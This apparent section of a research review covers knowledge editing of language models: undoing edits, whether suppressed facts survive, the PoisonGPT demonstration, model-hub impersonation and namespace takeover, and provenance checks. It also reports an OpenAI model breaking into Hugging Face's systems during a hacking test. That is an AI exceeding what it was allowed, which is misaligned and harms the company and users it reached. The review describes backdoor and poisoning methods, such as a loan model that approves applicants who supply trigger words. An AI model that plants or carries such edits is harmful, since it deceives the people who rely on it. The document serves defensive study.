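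Evidence that an edit was malicious has to come from outside the model. For example, a publisher might announce that it has updated its model's answer about the German chancellor, and an examiner might then find an undisclosed edit in the same weights that produces a false answer about vaccines. The false answer and the publisher's silence would be good reasons for suspicion, but a researcher could have left an experimental edit in the model by mistake. Records of who made the edit and why would help to determine whether it was malicious.

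## Removing edits and how long they last

The surest way to remove an edit is to go back to a copy of the model saved before the edit. Without such a copy, researchers have undone most ROME edits by deleting parts of the edited matrix, but this removes the new answer more often than it brings back the old one. Ordinary fine-tuning can erase edits or leave nearly all of them in place, depending on the model and the methods used.

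### Going back to a trusted copy

Restoring the original weights removes every edit, whatever method the editor used. If the model also contains changes worth keeping, copying back only the matrices that the edit altered may be enough.

Sometimes users can't go back to the original model. A company might train and edit a medical model in private and publish only the edited version. A developer might withdraw an old release, or a user might not know which of several uploads came first. Even when the original is available, a team that finds a planted falsehood after months of fine-tuning would have to repeat that work on the clean model.

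### Deleting the largest pieces of a matrix

Youssef and colleagues developed a method that needs neither the original weights nor any information about the edited fact. It uses singular value decomposition (SVD), which splits a matrix into a sum of rank-one pieces:

$$W = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^T + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^T + \sigma_3 u_3 v_3^T + \dots$$

The vectors u and v give each piece its direction, and the singular value σ gives its size. The pieces are ordered from largest to smallest. A ROME update is also a rank-one matrix, usually a large one, so much of it should end up in the first few pieces. The method therefore deletes the first k pieces.

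In a small example, the original matrix has the entries 2 and 1, and an edit adds 9 to the second entry:

$$\begin{bmatrix}2&0\\0&1\end{bmatrix} + \begin{bmatrix}0&0\\0&9\end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix}2&0\\0&10\end{bmatrix}$$

The largest piece of the edited matrix is the 10, and deleting it leaves 2 and 0. This removes the edit, but also the 1 that was there before it. This is one reason removing a new answer is easier than recovering an old one. Another is that removal only requires the new answer to stop being the most likely one, while recovery requires one particular answer to become more likely than every other word the model could produce.

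Youssef and colleagues tested the method on 310 single ROME edits per model, with k from 0 to 15. The table shows the results as percentages at each model's best k. The last column is what remains after subtracting the other two.

| Model | Original answer returns | New answer remains | Some other answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 94.5 | 1.3 | 4.2 |
| GPT-J | 80.0 | 2.3 | 17.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 80.0 | 6.5 | 13.5 |
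| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.9 | 26.1 | 11.0 |

In GPT2-XL, the largest piece was almost identical to the ROME update (a similarity of 0.98), and deleting it alone restored 87% of the original answers. In Llama 3, the edit was spread over several pieces, and deleting only the first restored 5%. A user without the original model couldn't know the best number of pieces to delete, but for ROME, deleting 15 every time would have been at most 1.3 points worse. Llama 3 did about as well on six general language tests after the deletion as before.

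These figures somewhat overstate recovery because they compare only the first token of each answer. For example, an unedited Qwen2.5 continued "Charles Nungesser is native to" with "the United States". After a MEMIT edit and its reversal, the model wrote "the region of the world", which counts as a match because both answers begin with "the". The original answer was also wrong, since Nungesser was a French pilot, so a perfect reversal would have restored an error.

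Edits made with other methods are harder to undo this way. For single MEMIT edits, the best recovery was 55% on Qwen2.5 and 75% on Mistral-7B. MEND edits were concentrated in the largest piece, and deleting it removed nearly all the new answers but restored only 71–74% of the old ones. Deleting more pieces reduced recovery.

AlphaEdit makes weaker changes. If the edit in the small example had added 0.5 instead of 9, the largest piece would be the original 2, and deleting it would do damage and leave the edit in place. On Llama 3, Youssef and colleagues had to delete 2,162 pieces from each edited matrix, more than half, to recover 64% of the original answers. Their general language tests covered only ROME edits with 15 pieces deleted, so it is unclear how much such a large deletion harms the model's general language ability. A user would also need to know the editing method to choose a sensible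 k.

### Removing one edit and keeping the others

SVD deletion doesn't distinguish a planted falsehood from a correction in the same matrix. In *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters and looked for a more selective method. They made 100 edits to a model, then tried to reverse 50 while keeping the rest.

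Their method shrinks individual entries of the vectors u and v in the largest pieces instead of deleting whole pieces. Each entry gets a "gate", a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much it shrinks. Training adjusts the gates until the model's answers about the 50 targeted facts match those it would give after full SVD deletion. A penalty discourages changes at tokens other than the last token of the subject's name. Jiang and colleagues also tried editing the targeted facts again with AlphaEdit, using the same answers as the goal.

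The table shows the results for ROME edits of CounterFact statements in Llama 3 8B, in per cent.

| Method | Targeted facts: answer matches the original model | Other edits: answer stays as edited |
|---|---|---|
| No reversal | 28 | 100 |
| Full SVD deletion | 79 | 31 |
| Gates | 76 | 84 |
| Editing again | 76 | 91 |

Full deletion would have removed most of a maintainer's corrections. The gates prevented much of this loss, though the simpler approach of editing again prevented slightly more. On zsRE, the gates reversed more of the targeted edits (73% against 61%) and kept about the same share of the others. Both approaches did worse on AlphaEdit's edits to CounterFact facts in Llama 3, where the gates reversed 50% of the targeted edits and kept 57% of the others.

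Selective reversal also requires a list of the facts to reverse. Jiang and colleagues assume that a detector has already supplied one, which is optimistic because detectors handle unfamiliar editing methods poorly. If a user knows that an answer is false and knows the true answer, editing in the true answer may be the most practical repair, although this adds another edit with its own side effects.

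### One mask for many edits

Holmov and colleagues found that a single set of deletions can reverse edits to many different facts. They trained a mask K, a grid of zeros and ones the same size as the edited matrix W′, and multiplied the two entry by entry:

$$W_{\text{masked}} = W' \odot K$$

In the mask, a one keeps a weight and a zero deletes it. A single mask was trained on 3,000 ROME edits, each with its own edited matrix. Training favoured masks that made the original answer more probable than the new one and kept the model's predictions close to those of the unedited model. It penalised masks that deleted more than 10% of the weights.

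On 1,700 ROME edits not used in training, the mask made the original answer more probable than the new one in 82% of cases for GPT-2 XL, 79% for LLaMA-3.2 3B and 68% for Qwen2.5 7B. On a stricter test, the masked model's top prediction matched the original model's in 77%, 72% and 66% of cases, respectively. Masks trained on MEMIT edits did about as well, although they covered only one of the layers MEMIT had changed.

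The test facts shared only 204 different true answers, so a mask could get some right by favouring common answers. That can't explain most of the result, because the ROME masks also reversed 77% of edits in GPT-2 XL and 59% in LLaMA-3.2 for ten relations absent from their training.

The mask can also obstruct new edits. When Holmov and colleagues applied it before editing, ROME's success rate fell from 98% to 38%. They suggest using masks to lock models against tampering. An attacker could probably avoid such a lock easily by editing a layer without a mask, since ROME works at many layers. Deleting any tenth of a layer's weights might make the layer harder to edit, so a comparison with random deletions would help show how much the choice of weights matters.

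Training the mask requires the original model and thousands of practice edits, and someone with the original model could normally reinstall it instead of repairing the edited one. The mask might be useful for a fine-tuned descendant of a public model, where reinstalling would lose the fine-tuning, but Holmov and colleagues tested it only on edited copies of the public models themselves. So far, it is mainly useful as evidence about what an edit does to the old fact.

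### Whether the old fact survives

The mask only deletes weights, the same ones for every edit, and adds no facts of its own. If applying it restores the original answer, the model must still contain the information behind that answer. This is the most convincing evidence that ROME and MEMIT suppress old facts rather than erase them.

Holmov and colleagues also measured how much each layer added to the score of the model's answer. In GPT-2 XL, a ROME edit made the edited layer's contribution 35 times as large as normal. Attention in later layers then amplified this signal, while the later MLP layers behaved much as before the edit. In LLaMA-3.2, the edited layer changed less, but attention rose sharply in layers 19 to 21. The mask removed these attention spikes in both models.

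More recent work recovers old answers without changing any weights. In *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026) trained a prefix of 16 vectors to go in front of a question. They used 1,000 edited facts for training and 1,000 others for testing, with three models and five editing methods, including MEMIT and AlphaEdit. With the prefix, the edited model's top prediction matched the original model's for 80% of the test facts on average, compared with 73% for the shared mask. The prefix worked about as well on AlphaEdit as on MEMIT, so AlphaEdit's subtler changes seem to leave the old answer recoverable too.

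A version of the prefix made of ordinary text recovered 49%. A user can type such a text into a normal chat window, but finding one requires access to the model's weights.

The prefix also raised the share of correct answers from unedited models, from 36% to 55% as judged by another language model. The share of answers that began with the exact expected words rose even more, from 21% to 51%, which suggests that the prefix partly just makes a model state the answer immediately. In edited models, the prefix weakened the edit's effect on the edited layers by 64–87%, but about equally for facts it recovered and facts it didn't. Baser and colleagues therefore don't claim to have found the cause, and they caution that recovering an old answer doesn't prove that the model still stores the fact intact. The prefix failed on 14–28% of the test facts, depending on the model and the editing method, and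 editing may have damaged some of those facts.

Suppression is a weakness when an edit is meant to correct a model. A model edited to name Merz instead of Scholz as Germany's chancellor may still contain everything it learned about Chancellor Scholz, and a question that doesn't trigger the edit can bring that information back. Holmov and colleagues think this is why edits so often fail to carry over to related facts. This explanation would also fit the earlier finding that reasoning models drift back to outdated answers as they write.

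The consequences are more serious when an edit is meant to remove private information. A model edited to give a different answer when asked for a person's phone number may stop giving the number in ordinary use but still reveal it to anyone who uses the right prefix, so such an edit shouldn't count as deletion.

### What fine-tuning does to edits

Developers often fine-tune a model after editing it, and people who download a model often fine-tune it too. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?* (Cheng, Youssef and colleagues, 2026) tested how well edits survive fine-tuning in 254 combinations of model, editing method, number of edits, test set and type of fine-tuning. The fine-tuning mostly used commonsense questions unrelated to the edited facts.

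How much fine-tuning weakens edits varies widely. LoRA fine-tuning of Llama2 after 1,000 AlphaEdit edits cut efficacy on zsRE from 93.2% to 50.5%, while full fine-tuning of GPT-J after 1,000 MEMIT edits lowered it only from 99.1% to 98.7%. The table shows efficacy in per cent for 100 zsRE edits.

| Editing method | Model | Before fine-tuning | After LoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
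| MEMIT | GPT-J | 99.1 | 88.8 | 98.0 |
| MEMIT | GPT2-XL | 80.0 | 58.4 | 81.2 |
| MEMIT | Llama2 | 86.0 | 76.3 | 22.7 |
| AlphaEdit | GPT-J | 99.3 | 84.7 | 98.5 |
| AlphaEdit | GPT2-XL | 97.2 | 67.8 | 18.0 |
| AlphaEdit | Llama2 | 93.3 | 58.0 | 21.8 |

Full fine-tuning erased most edits in Llama2 but hardly any in GPT-J, where the lighter LoRA method erased more. Survival didn't depend on the editing method alone either, since MEMIT's edits survived full fine-tuning in two models but were mostly lost in the third. Edits were usually more fragile when there were more of them. With 10,000 MEMIT edits to GPT-J, for example, LoRA cut efficacy from 96.6% to 66.5%.

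AlphaEdit's edits were generally easier to erase than MEMIT's, which may be because they are weaker. Cheng and colleagues found that the edits which disappeared had changed the model's internal vectors less than those which survived. Fine-tuning also alters earlier layers, which can change the subject's key so that it no longer matches the edit. Cheng and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning can freely overwrite the directions AlphaEdit uses, because the model's existing knowledge doesn't depend on them. This explanation is doubtful. A weight matrix's gradient is built from the layer's inputs, so training on texts that don't use a direction should barely change the matrix in that direction.

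When fine-tuning erases an edit, the model doesn't always return to its original answer. One edit replaced Paris with Philadelphia as the city where the engraver Laurent Cars worked, but after fine-tuning the model answered London. Some failed edits also started to work after fine-tuning. An edit meant to make English the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux first produced "United States", then "English" after fine-tuning. Cheng and colleagues think fine-tuning had removed other edits that were interfering with this one.

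They also recommend removing edits by fine-tuning only the edited layers. With 100 AlphaEdit edits to Llama2, this cut efficacy on CounterFact from 96% to 66%, while fine-tuning all layers supposedly left it at 98%. But that 98%, and the corresponding 90.55% for 1,000 edits, exactly match the study's main results for a different model, GPT2-XL. The main results for Llama2 are 61% and 57%. If the figures were mixed up, fine-tuning all layers removes at least as many edits, and the recommendation has little support.

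A maintainer should therefore retest every correction after fine-tuning and repeat any that have failed. In the few direct comparisons of training data, edits usually faded more after training on HotpotQA, a set of multi-step factual questions, than after training on commonsense questions.

Someone who has downloaded a suspect model can't rely on their own fine-tuning to remove implanted falsehoods. Fine-tuning might leave a falsehood in place, as full fine-tuning did with nearly all the MEMIT edits to GPT-J, or replace it with a different wrong answer. An attacker could also fine-tune a test copy in advance and choose an editing method whose results last. The only way to know whether a particular falsehood is gone is to ask the model about it in several different wordings.

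### Reversing in-context edits

An in-context edit disappears when someone deletes it from the prompt. A user of a hosted model may not be able to delete it, because the operator or an attacker can add text that the user never sees. In *How to Make LLMs Forget*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2024) trained between one and ten artificial tokens that the user could add to cancel such an edit. The tokens sit between the hidden text and the user's question, and were meant to make the model answer as if the hidden text weren't there.

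Averaged over all settings, the trained tokens restored the original answer for 67% of edits on GPT2-XL, 81% on GPT-J and 84% on Llama 3.1 8B. They also changed about 9–16% of answers when there was no edit, so Youssef and colleagues suggest using them only when a detector has flagged an answer. Because they work by making the model ignore earlier text, they would cancel an operator's correction as readily as a falsehood.

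The artificial tokens aren't words, so a user can't type them into a chat window. Tokens from the model's normal vocabulary would be more practical, but they were unreliable on the GPT models and never restored more than 1% of answers on Llama 3.1. On the GPT models, a marker that normally opens a new text restored up to 76% of answers by itself.

### Reversing synthetic document finetuning

There seems to be no published test of reversing SDF, and the results for ROME and MEMIT may not carry over. Those methods use a single statement to compute a strong change to a few matrices, whereas SDF trains the model on thousands of documents. The change SDF makes may not be concentrated in the largest components of one matrix, and the shared mask was trained on a different kind of edit.

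Some edits are easy to remove. If the publisher supplies the LoRA weights as a separate file, a user can run the model without them. With the prompt-conditioned version from Sutradhar and Roger, deleting the false statement from the system prompt removes the source of the belief, but the model keeps the training that made it so likely to treat the prompt as true.

An obvious way to try to remove a falsehood merged into the weights is to fine-tune the model again on documents that state the truth. Slocum and colleagues found that SDF works best when the documents state the fact directly and agree with one another, and that realistic style and credible sources matter much less. If the same holds for replacing a false belief, the corrective documents would be fairly easy to generate. But whoever wrote them would need to know the falsehood, and the model might learn to repeat the true answer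 while still relying on the false one in other tasks. A test would therefore have to measure belief depth as well as efficacy.

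## Whether easy editing creates a new risk

In *Position*, which appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2025, Youssef and colleagues argue that knowledge editing poses serious safety risks that have had too little attention. Their argument rests on four premises:

1. Editing tools are free and cheap to run.
2. Edits work, even when a user rewords the question.
3. Edits go unnoticed, because the model otherwise behaves as before.
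4. Altered models can reach users without anyone checking them.

There is good evidence that editing takes few resources and that people can upload altered models to model-sharing sites without being stopped. Edits are less reliable and harder to hide than Youssef and colleagues suggest, though a careful attacker could work around both problems. It is much less clear that the risk is new, because prompts, fine-tuning and web pages can spread the same falsehoods, sometimes with less effort.

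### What an edit costs

Youssef and colleagues report that changing ten facts in LLaMA-7B takes less than 7 seconds with MEND, once someone has trained its editing network, and almost 170 seconds with MEMIT. Both figures come from *EasyEdit* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which introduced a free library of editing methods. MEND used 46 GB of graphics memory and MEMIT 33 GB. Most home computers have less, but anyone can rent a suitable machine by the hour.

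Neither time includes the preparation. Training MEND's network took over 7 hours and more than 60 GB of memory in *Editing Large Language Models* (2023). MEMIT needs C₀, a matrix that summarises the keys already in the store. *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation* (Gupta, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the original procedure computes C₀ from about 44 million tokens for each edited layer, which took 36 hours for GPT-J and 40 hours for Llama-2-7B on a single GPU. With this step included, the first ten edits to a new model of that size would take about 850 times as long as the 170 seconds for the edits alone.

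Gupta and colleagues also found that nearly all of this preparation is unnecessary. MEMIT's formula inverts a matrix made by adding up one rank-one matrix per key, and the inverse exists only if there are at least as many independent keys as there are entries in each key. For GPT-J, that minimum is 16,384. MEMIT worked almost as well with twice that many tokens, less than 0.1% of the original 44 million, while Llama-2-7B needed about ten times its minimum. Preparation then takes minutes. However, they didn't test whether the smaller sample does more damage to the model's general performance, which would matter to an attacker who wants to stay hidden.

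Even the slow version is affordable. At $2 per chip-hour, the price used earlier for a faster chip, 40 hours would cost $80, and the ten edits themselves would cost less than ten cents. C₀ is the same for every edit to a given model, so one person can compute it and share it.

Timings from other studies differ by a factor of three or four. *Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2026) reports 183 seconds for ten MEMIT edits on LLaMA3-8B. *Should We Really Edit Language Models?* (2024) reports four and a half minutes for ten MEMIT edits on Llama2-7B, and 24 seconds with MEND. In *EtCon* (2025), FT-M, which just fine-tunes one layer, was faster than two specialised methods. A single edit to Qwen2.5-7B took 0.6 seconds with FT-M, 7.4 with AlphaEdit and 7.8 with MEMIT.

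The premise about cost therefore still holds, and the missing preparation time hardly matters. An attacker's main expenses are probably testing the edit on many wordings and, above all, getting people to use the model.

### Whether edits work and stay hidden

Youssef and colleagues cite ROME's scores on GPT2-XL, 99.8% for efficacy and 88.1% for generalization, as evidence that edits work. Scores like these are much lower when the model has to write its own answer. But an attacker doesn't need a high average, because they can test each attempt and publish only one that works. ROME failed on 44% of questions in the smaller of the realistic tests by Yang and colleagues. If failures were independent, five different versions of an edit would all fail only 1.6% of the time. They surely aren't independent, since some facts are harder to change than others, but an attacker can usually pick another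 fact.

Editing can break models, but that doesn't rule out malicious use. Collapse mostly comes from long runs of edits, such as the thousands of corrections a maintainer might need, and an attacker might need to implant only one falsehood. Youssef and colleagues argue instead that researchers have repaired the worst faults in ROME, and that methods other than locate-and-edit seemed free of such side effects. Their second point is weakened by the AlphaEdit tests, in which MEND collapsed after 2,000 edits.

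A single edit can be hard to detect because it barely changes scores on general benchmarks, although questions about closely related facts often reveal it. Youssef and colleagues add that a weight edit doesn't slow the model down, and that users who notice a false answer will probably assume it's an ordinary AI mistake. This seems plausible, but the studies they cite show that people find generated text credible, not that they fail to suspect tampering.

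A precise edit is hard to notice because it changes few answers, which also limits the harm it can do. Suppose 1,000 people each ask an edited model 1,000 questions, and one question in 100,000 concerns the edited fact. The model would give the false answer at most ten times. An attacker could choose a fact that people ask about more often, but then more users would already know the right answer.

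Attackers may gain more from editing for purposes other than implanting false facts. Youssef and colleagues describe BadEdit, a method that uses as few as 15 poisoned samples to install a backdoor in about 120 seconds, and the backdoor survives fine-tuning. In their example, a bank uses a model to judge loan applications, and the model always approves applicants who include the trigger words. This benefits an attacker much more clearly than making a model wrong about history, and ordinary test questions would never activate the backdoor.

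### PoisonGPT

In July 2023 the company Mithril Security tested the whole sequence, from edit to distribution. In *PoisonGPT*, Huynh and Hardouin describe downloading GPT-J from the page of its developer, the research group EleutherAI, and using ROME to make one change. They gave ROME the unfinished sentence "The first man who landed on the moon was" and the new answer "Yuri Gagarin". The correct answer is Neil Armstrong; Gagarin was the first person in space.

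They then uploaded the edited model to Hugging Face, a site for sharing open-weight models, under the publisher name "EleuterAI", which leaves out an "h". They imagined a school that builds a history chatbot on the model without noticing the misspelling. A student who asks who first set foot on the moon gets the false answer, while another question gets a correct one. The student's wording differs from the sentence used for the edit, so the edit generalized to at least one other wording. Huynh and Hardouin don't report a success rate across many wordings.

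They also compared the original and edited models on the ToxiGen benchmark and found a difference of only 0.1% in accuracy. They argued from this that a site couldn't protect its users by testing models before accepting them, because the edited copy would pass any threshold that the original passed. But ToxiGen tests whether a model recognises hate speech. It has no questions about the moon landing or other astronauts, so we can learn almost nothing from the result about whether the edit disturbed related facts. A short quiz on the history of spaceflight would have been a much more demanding test. Their broader point is still right, since a site can't quiz every model on every fact.

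Vice's *Researchers Demonstrate AI ‘Supply Chain’ Disinfo Attack With 'PoisonGPT'* (2023) called the project a "promotional stunt" as well as a proof of concept. Mithril was developing a product to certify where models come from, and it used its post to invite readers to join the waiting list. Brigitte Tousignant, Hugging Face's head of communications, said the framing served as an advertisement and that Mithril had really shown how little is known about training data. She agreed that provenance is a key issue and that tests of models can miss important behaviour. Mithril had been in contact with Hugging Face beforehand but hadn't mentioned that it would upload the model. Huynh, Mithril's chief executive, conceded that more coordination would have been useful.

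The demonstration is also weak evidence that the attack would fool anyone. The model had just over 40 downloads before Hugging Face disabled it, and Huynh told Vice he was fairly sure these came from people who knew about the edit and wanted to study it. The page warned that it wasn't the real EleutherAI and was for research only, though it didn't mention the false fact. Huynh and Hardouin acknowledged that the lookalike name works only if a user misspells the real one, and that Hugging Face lets only EleutherAI's administrators upload to the real account.

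PoisonGPT shows that Hugging Face accepted a model with a planted falsehood under a misleading name, and removed it after its creators had publicly said what it was. A commercial motive doesn't change that. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, later added the case to ATLAS, its catalogue of attacks on AI systems. A copy of the entry on PromptRiskDB, a site that republishes such records, describes the case as an exercise. MITRE's listing is also weak evidence against the complaint by Youssef and colleagues that institutions are unaware of the problem.

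### Impersonation on model hubs since 2023

Imitating a trusted publisher has worked much better for criminals than it did for Mithril. On 7 May 2026 the security company HiddenLayer, in *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"*, reported a fake copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter, an open-weight model that removes personal details from text. The fake copied OpenAI's description almost word for word and included a script that infected Windows computers with a program for stealing passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the fake reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in 18 hours, and that researchers found the same kind of loader script in six more repositories.

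The attackers had probably inflated the download count, so nobody knows how many people were deceived. The danger came from the script, and there was no sign of an edited fact. The case supports the idea that a lookalike can become very visible on a major site, but it doesn't show that anyone is spreading false facts this way. An edited fact would also be harder for security software to detect, because the software looks for the suspicious things malware has to do on the user's computer, and an edited weight matrix contains only numbers, like any other.

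An attacker can also use a publisher's exact name, without relying on a misspelling. Saraf and Balassiano (2025), in *Model Namespace Reuse*, found that when a publisher deletes its Hugging Face account, anyone can register the old name and upload a new model at the old address. Software that fetches the model by name then gets the replacement. If the publisher had moved its models to a new account before deleting the old one, Hugging Face would redirect requests to the new account until the attacker took over the old name, so users wouldn't notice any interruption.

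Saraf and Balassiano tested this on the model catalogues of Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. Both included models whose original publishers had disappeared. For each service, they registered one of the abandoned names, uploaded a model containing hidden code, and gained access to the machine that ran it. Google has since begun daily scans for orphaned models. The researchers used malicious code because its success is easy to see, but the same method would have worked for an edited model. This weakens the PoisonGPT post's reassurance that impersonation depends on user error.

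In another demonstration in ATLAS, also reproduced in PromptRiskDB, a researcher registered an unverified Hugging Face organisation in the name of a real company. The company's employees joined it and uploaded private models, which the researcher could then alter. The researcher added malware to one, and separately used EasyEdit to show that an attacker could put false facts into Llama-2-7B. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) reported that only 3.19% of organisations on Hugging Face had verified their identity.

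An intruder who controlled Hugging Face could alter models even on genuine accounts. In July 2026 an automated agent broke into the company's systems and reached some internal data sets and credentials. ThaiCERT's *Hugging Face, Major Open-Source AI Platform, Hacked by Automated AI Agent* (2026) reported that the company had initially found no evidence of changes to public models. OpenAI later said that one of its models had carried out the attack during a test of the model's hacking abilities, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI says model test was behind Hugging Face hack*.

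### Most people use hosted models

Youssef and colleagues accept that most people use hosted products such as ChatGPT and Claude, whose developers control the weights. Someone who edits a downloaded copy of Llama can't change ChatGPT's answers. But they argue that some users, such as journalists and organisations with strict privacy requirements, prefer models they can run themselves, and that these users may pass false answers on to a much larger audience.

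The reply shows that some people are exposed, but Youssef and colleagues give no figures for how many journalists run local models, or how many of those choose a stranger's modified version over the developer's own release. The second number matters more, because a journalist who downloads Llama from Meta's account isn't exposed to an edit that someone else uploaded. Their warning about developers' own employees is correct, but it is little evidence that easy editing creates a new risk, because a person with access to a company's weights could also change the training data or the system prompt, and doesn't need a method that runs in seconds.

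A better reply, which they don't make, is that a hosted chatbot can run on an open-weight model. A business can build its own chatbot on a downloaded model and offer it to customers who never learn which model it is. The imaginary school in the PoisonGPT post did this, and the catalogues that Saraf and Balassiano tested exist to make it easy. The objection therefore greatly lowers the estimate of how many people are at risk, but the number still at risk is unknown.

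### Other ways to spread a falsehood

The hardest objection to answer is that the risk may not be new, since unedited models already produce misinformation and show bias, and an attacker has many other ways to spread a false claim. Youssef and colleagues reply that edits can be more targeted and more severe, and that existing methods for detecting bias and misinformation often rely on broad patterns that a single edit wouldn't produce. Comparing editing with the alternatives helps in judging this reply.

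| Route | Access the attacker needs | Cost | Depth | Traceability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight edit (ROME, MEMIT) | The weights, and a way to get the altered model to users | Seconds or minutes of computing, after some preparation | Usually shallow | The change stays in every copy, and comparison with the original can reveal the fact |
| Fine-tuning on synthetic documents (SDF) | The same | A few dollars or more for documents, plus the training | Often deep if the claim is plausible | The change stays in every copy, but the exact claim is harder to recover |
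| Altered prompt | Control of text that reaches the model | Almost nothing | Lasts only while the text is there, and users can often argue the model out of it | The operator can check its own prompts, but users usually can't see them |
| Poisoned training data | A place to publish text that a developer will collect | Little to publish, with no guarantee that it has any effect | Unpredictable | Hard to find in a huge body of text |
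| Web page that a chatbot finds by searching | A website | The time it takes to write a page | Lasts only while the chatbot finds and trusts the page | The page is public |
| Ordinary publishing | An audience | From nothing to the price of a campaign | Depends on the readers | The text is public, though its author may be hidden |

The strongest alternative to editing a model is publishing a false web page. *Poisoning AI Training Data* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a journalist who published a page about an invented talent for eating hot dogs. In less than 24 hours, Google's Gemini app, the AI answers in Google Search and ChatGPT were repeating the claim, though Claude did not. Some answers noted that it might be a joke, but for a while they seemed to treat it as less of one after the journalist added that the page wasn't satire. The cause was almost certainly web search rather than the poisoned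 training data of Schneier's title, since developers don't retrain their models overnight. The page also had no competition, because nobody else had written about which technology journalists eat the most hot dogs. A page claiming that Gagarin walked on the moon would have to compete with thousands of accurate ones. Still, one page put a falsehood into products with enormous audiences in a day, while PoisonGPT was downloaded about 40 times.

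Poisoning the training data is a slower way to reach hosted models. Hackaday's *It Only Takes A Handful Of Samples To Poison Any Size LLM* (2025) describes research by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute in which 250 documents were enough to install a backdoor in models of every size tested. A false fact would probably need more documents, because it has to outweigh the true statements in the same data, whereas nothing in the data contradicts a backdoor's made-up trigger.

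*Benchmarking and Rethinking Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2025) found that supplying a fact in the prompt takes less time than writing it into the weights. An attacker must first gain access to the prompt, but this can happen in a widely used product, as the unauthorised change to Grok's instructions in 2025 showed.

A weight edit does have some advantages over all of these. It works offline and gives the user no suspicious source to inspect. Accurate web pages can't counteract the false fact unless the model can search for them. A weight edit therefore suits a patient attacker with a specific target, such as a medical model that a few hospitals run on their own machines.

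But ordinary fine-tuning has the same advantages. SDF takes longer and costs more than ROME, but it produces falsehoods that hold up much better in conversation, and FT-M is faster than either. Without specialised editing tools, someone could still plant a false fact in an open-weight model for a small sum. The claim that edits are more severe is also unsupported, since none of the experiments compared the harm to people from an edited model with the harm from an unedited model's ordinary errors. The risk that Youssef and colleagues describe is real, but most of it applies to any modified open-weight model. Easy editing seems to add to that risk mainly by reducing the time and skill required.

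### Whether anyone has done it

A brief web search in December 2026 found no confirmed case of someone circulating a model with a maliciously edited fact. PoisonGPT and the ATLAS case involving Llama-2-7B are demonstrations by researchers. The malicious models that security researchers have found in circulation carried malware instead. heise online's *Hugging Face* reports on manipulated models that opened infected computers to remote control. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (halaali198, 2026) describes a supposed language model that contained no real weights, only a 10-kilobyte program. It had been up for three days and downloaded 108 times, and none of the site's scanners had flagged it.

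No known case isn't the same as no case. If there are n edited models in circulation and each has a probability p of being found and publicly confirmed, the chance that none comes to light is

$$P(\text{no known case}) = (1-p)^n$$

if the discoveries are independent. With 20 such models and a 5% chance for each, this comes to about 36%. Nobody knows either number, but p is probably small. Users are likely to treat a false answer as a normal error, and few people compare a downloaded model with its original.

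The absence of cases is better evidence against a large problem than against a small one. With 200 edited models and the same 5% chance, the probability of seeing none would be about 0.004%. Attempts are also likely to have been few so far, because stolen passwords bring in money directly and a false answer about a drug or a politician usually doesn't. Propagandists and people with a grudge or a commercial interest in a particular claim are the most likely to want such an edit, and for now they can reach more people with a web page.

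### Who is most exposed

Youssef and colleagues divide the people affected into four groups and rate each one.

| Group | Vulnerability | Likelihood of attack | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers who create models | Low | High | High |
| People who fine-tune existing models | Low | High | Medium |
| Direct users of open-weight models | Medium | High | Medium |
| Indirect users, who read or rely on a model's output | High | High | Medium |

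These ratings are based on judgement rather than measurement. The likelihood of attack is rated "high" for every group, so it doesn't distinguish between them, and that rating is hard to defend when no attack is known. The vulnerability ratings are more useful. Developers train their own models, so they face little danger except from their staff, though their reputation could suffer if someone redistributes an altered version. Indirect users are the most vulnerable because they may not know that a model was involved. For example, someone reading a news article can't check which model the journalist used.

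Youssef and colleagues' low rating for people who fine-tune models looks too optimistic. They base it on this group's skills and its reliance on trustworthy models. But skilled engineers write the software that fetches models by name, and Saraf and Balassiano found model names that attackers could take over in thousands of open-source projects, including some from prominent organisations. Fine-tuning also doesn't reliably remove an edit, so a company could fine-tune an altered model for its own field and pass the falsehood on under its own trusted name.

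Indirect users are vulnerable, but they encounter the falsehood only if a direct user asks about the edited fact, fails to notice the error and publishes the answer. A journalist, for example, is more likely to trigger the edit when using a model to look up facts than when using it to polish sentences.

The people most at risk are therefore those who run a stranger's modified version of an open-weight model, without web search, for questions they can't easily check. A small clinic using a downloaded medical model would be exposed, and so would its patients. A newsroom that works offline to protect its sources is in a similar position if it picks a summarising model from an unfamiliar publisher. Someone who asks ChatGPT about the moon landing faces little risk from ROME and somewhat more from inaccurate web pages the chatbot may find.

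## Provenance, law and responsibility for modified models

A clinic that downloads a medical model from a stranger can't test every answer, but it can check who published the model and whether anyone has changed the files since. These checks can't show that the model's answers are true. The law adds little protection against a single edited fact. In the EU, someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a set amount of computation, which is millions of times what an edit needs. Stricter remedies are possible, but some would let one organisation control what everyone else may correct.

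### What each kind of record proves

Suppose a developer releases an open-weight model, a small company fine-tunes it on medical texts and publishes the result, and a clinic downloads the company's version. The clinic could check a hash, a signature and a record of the training.

A model usually comes as several files, and Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes a manifest that lists the path and hash of each one. If the clinic's files produce the same hashes, the clinic has exactly the files on the list. But an attacker who can replace the model on a website can often replace the list too.

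The company signs the list with a private key, and anyone can use the matching public key to check that the signature is the company's. With Sigstore, a free signing service, the company doesn't have to guard one key for years. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that the signer proves its identity and receives a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate then go into a public log, where the company can find the entry if a rogue employee signs an altered model in its name.

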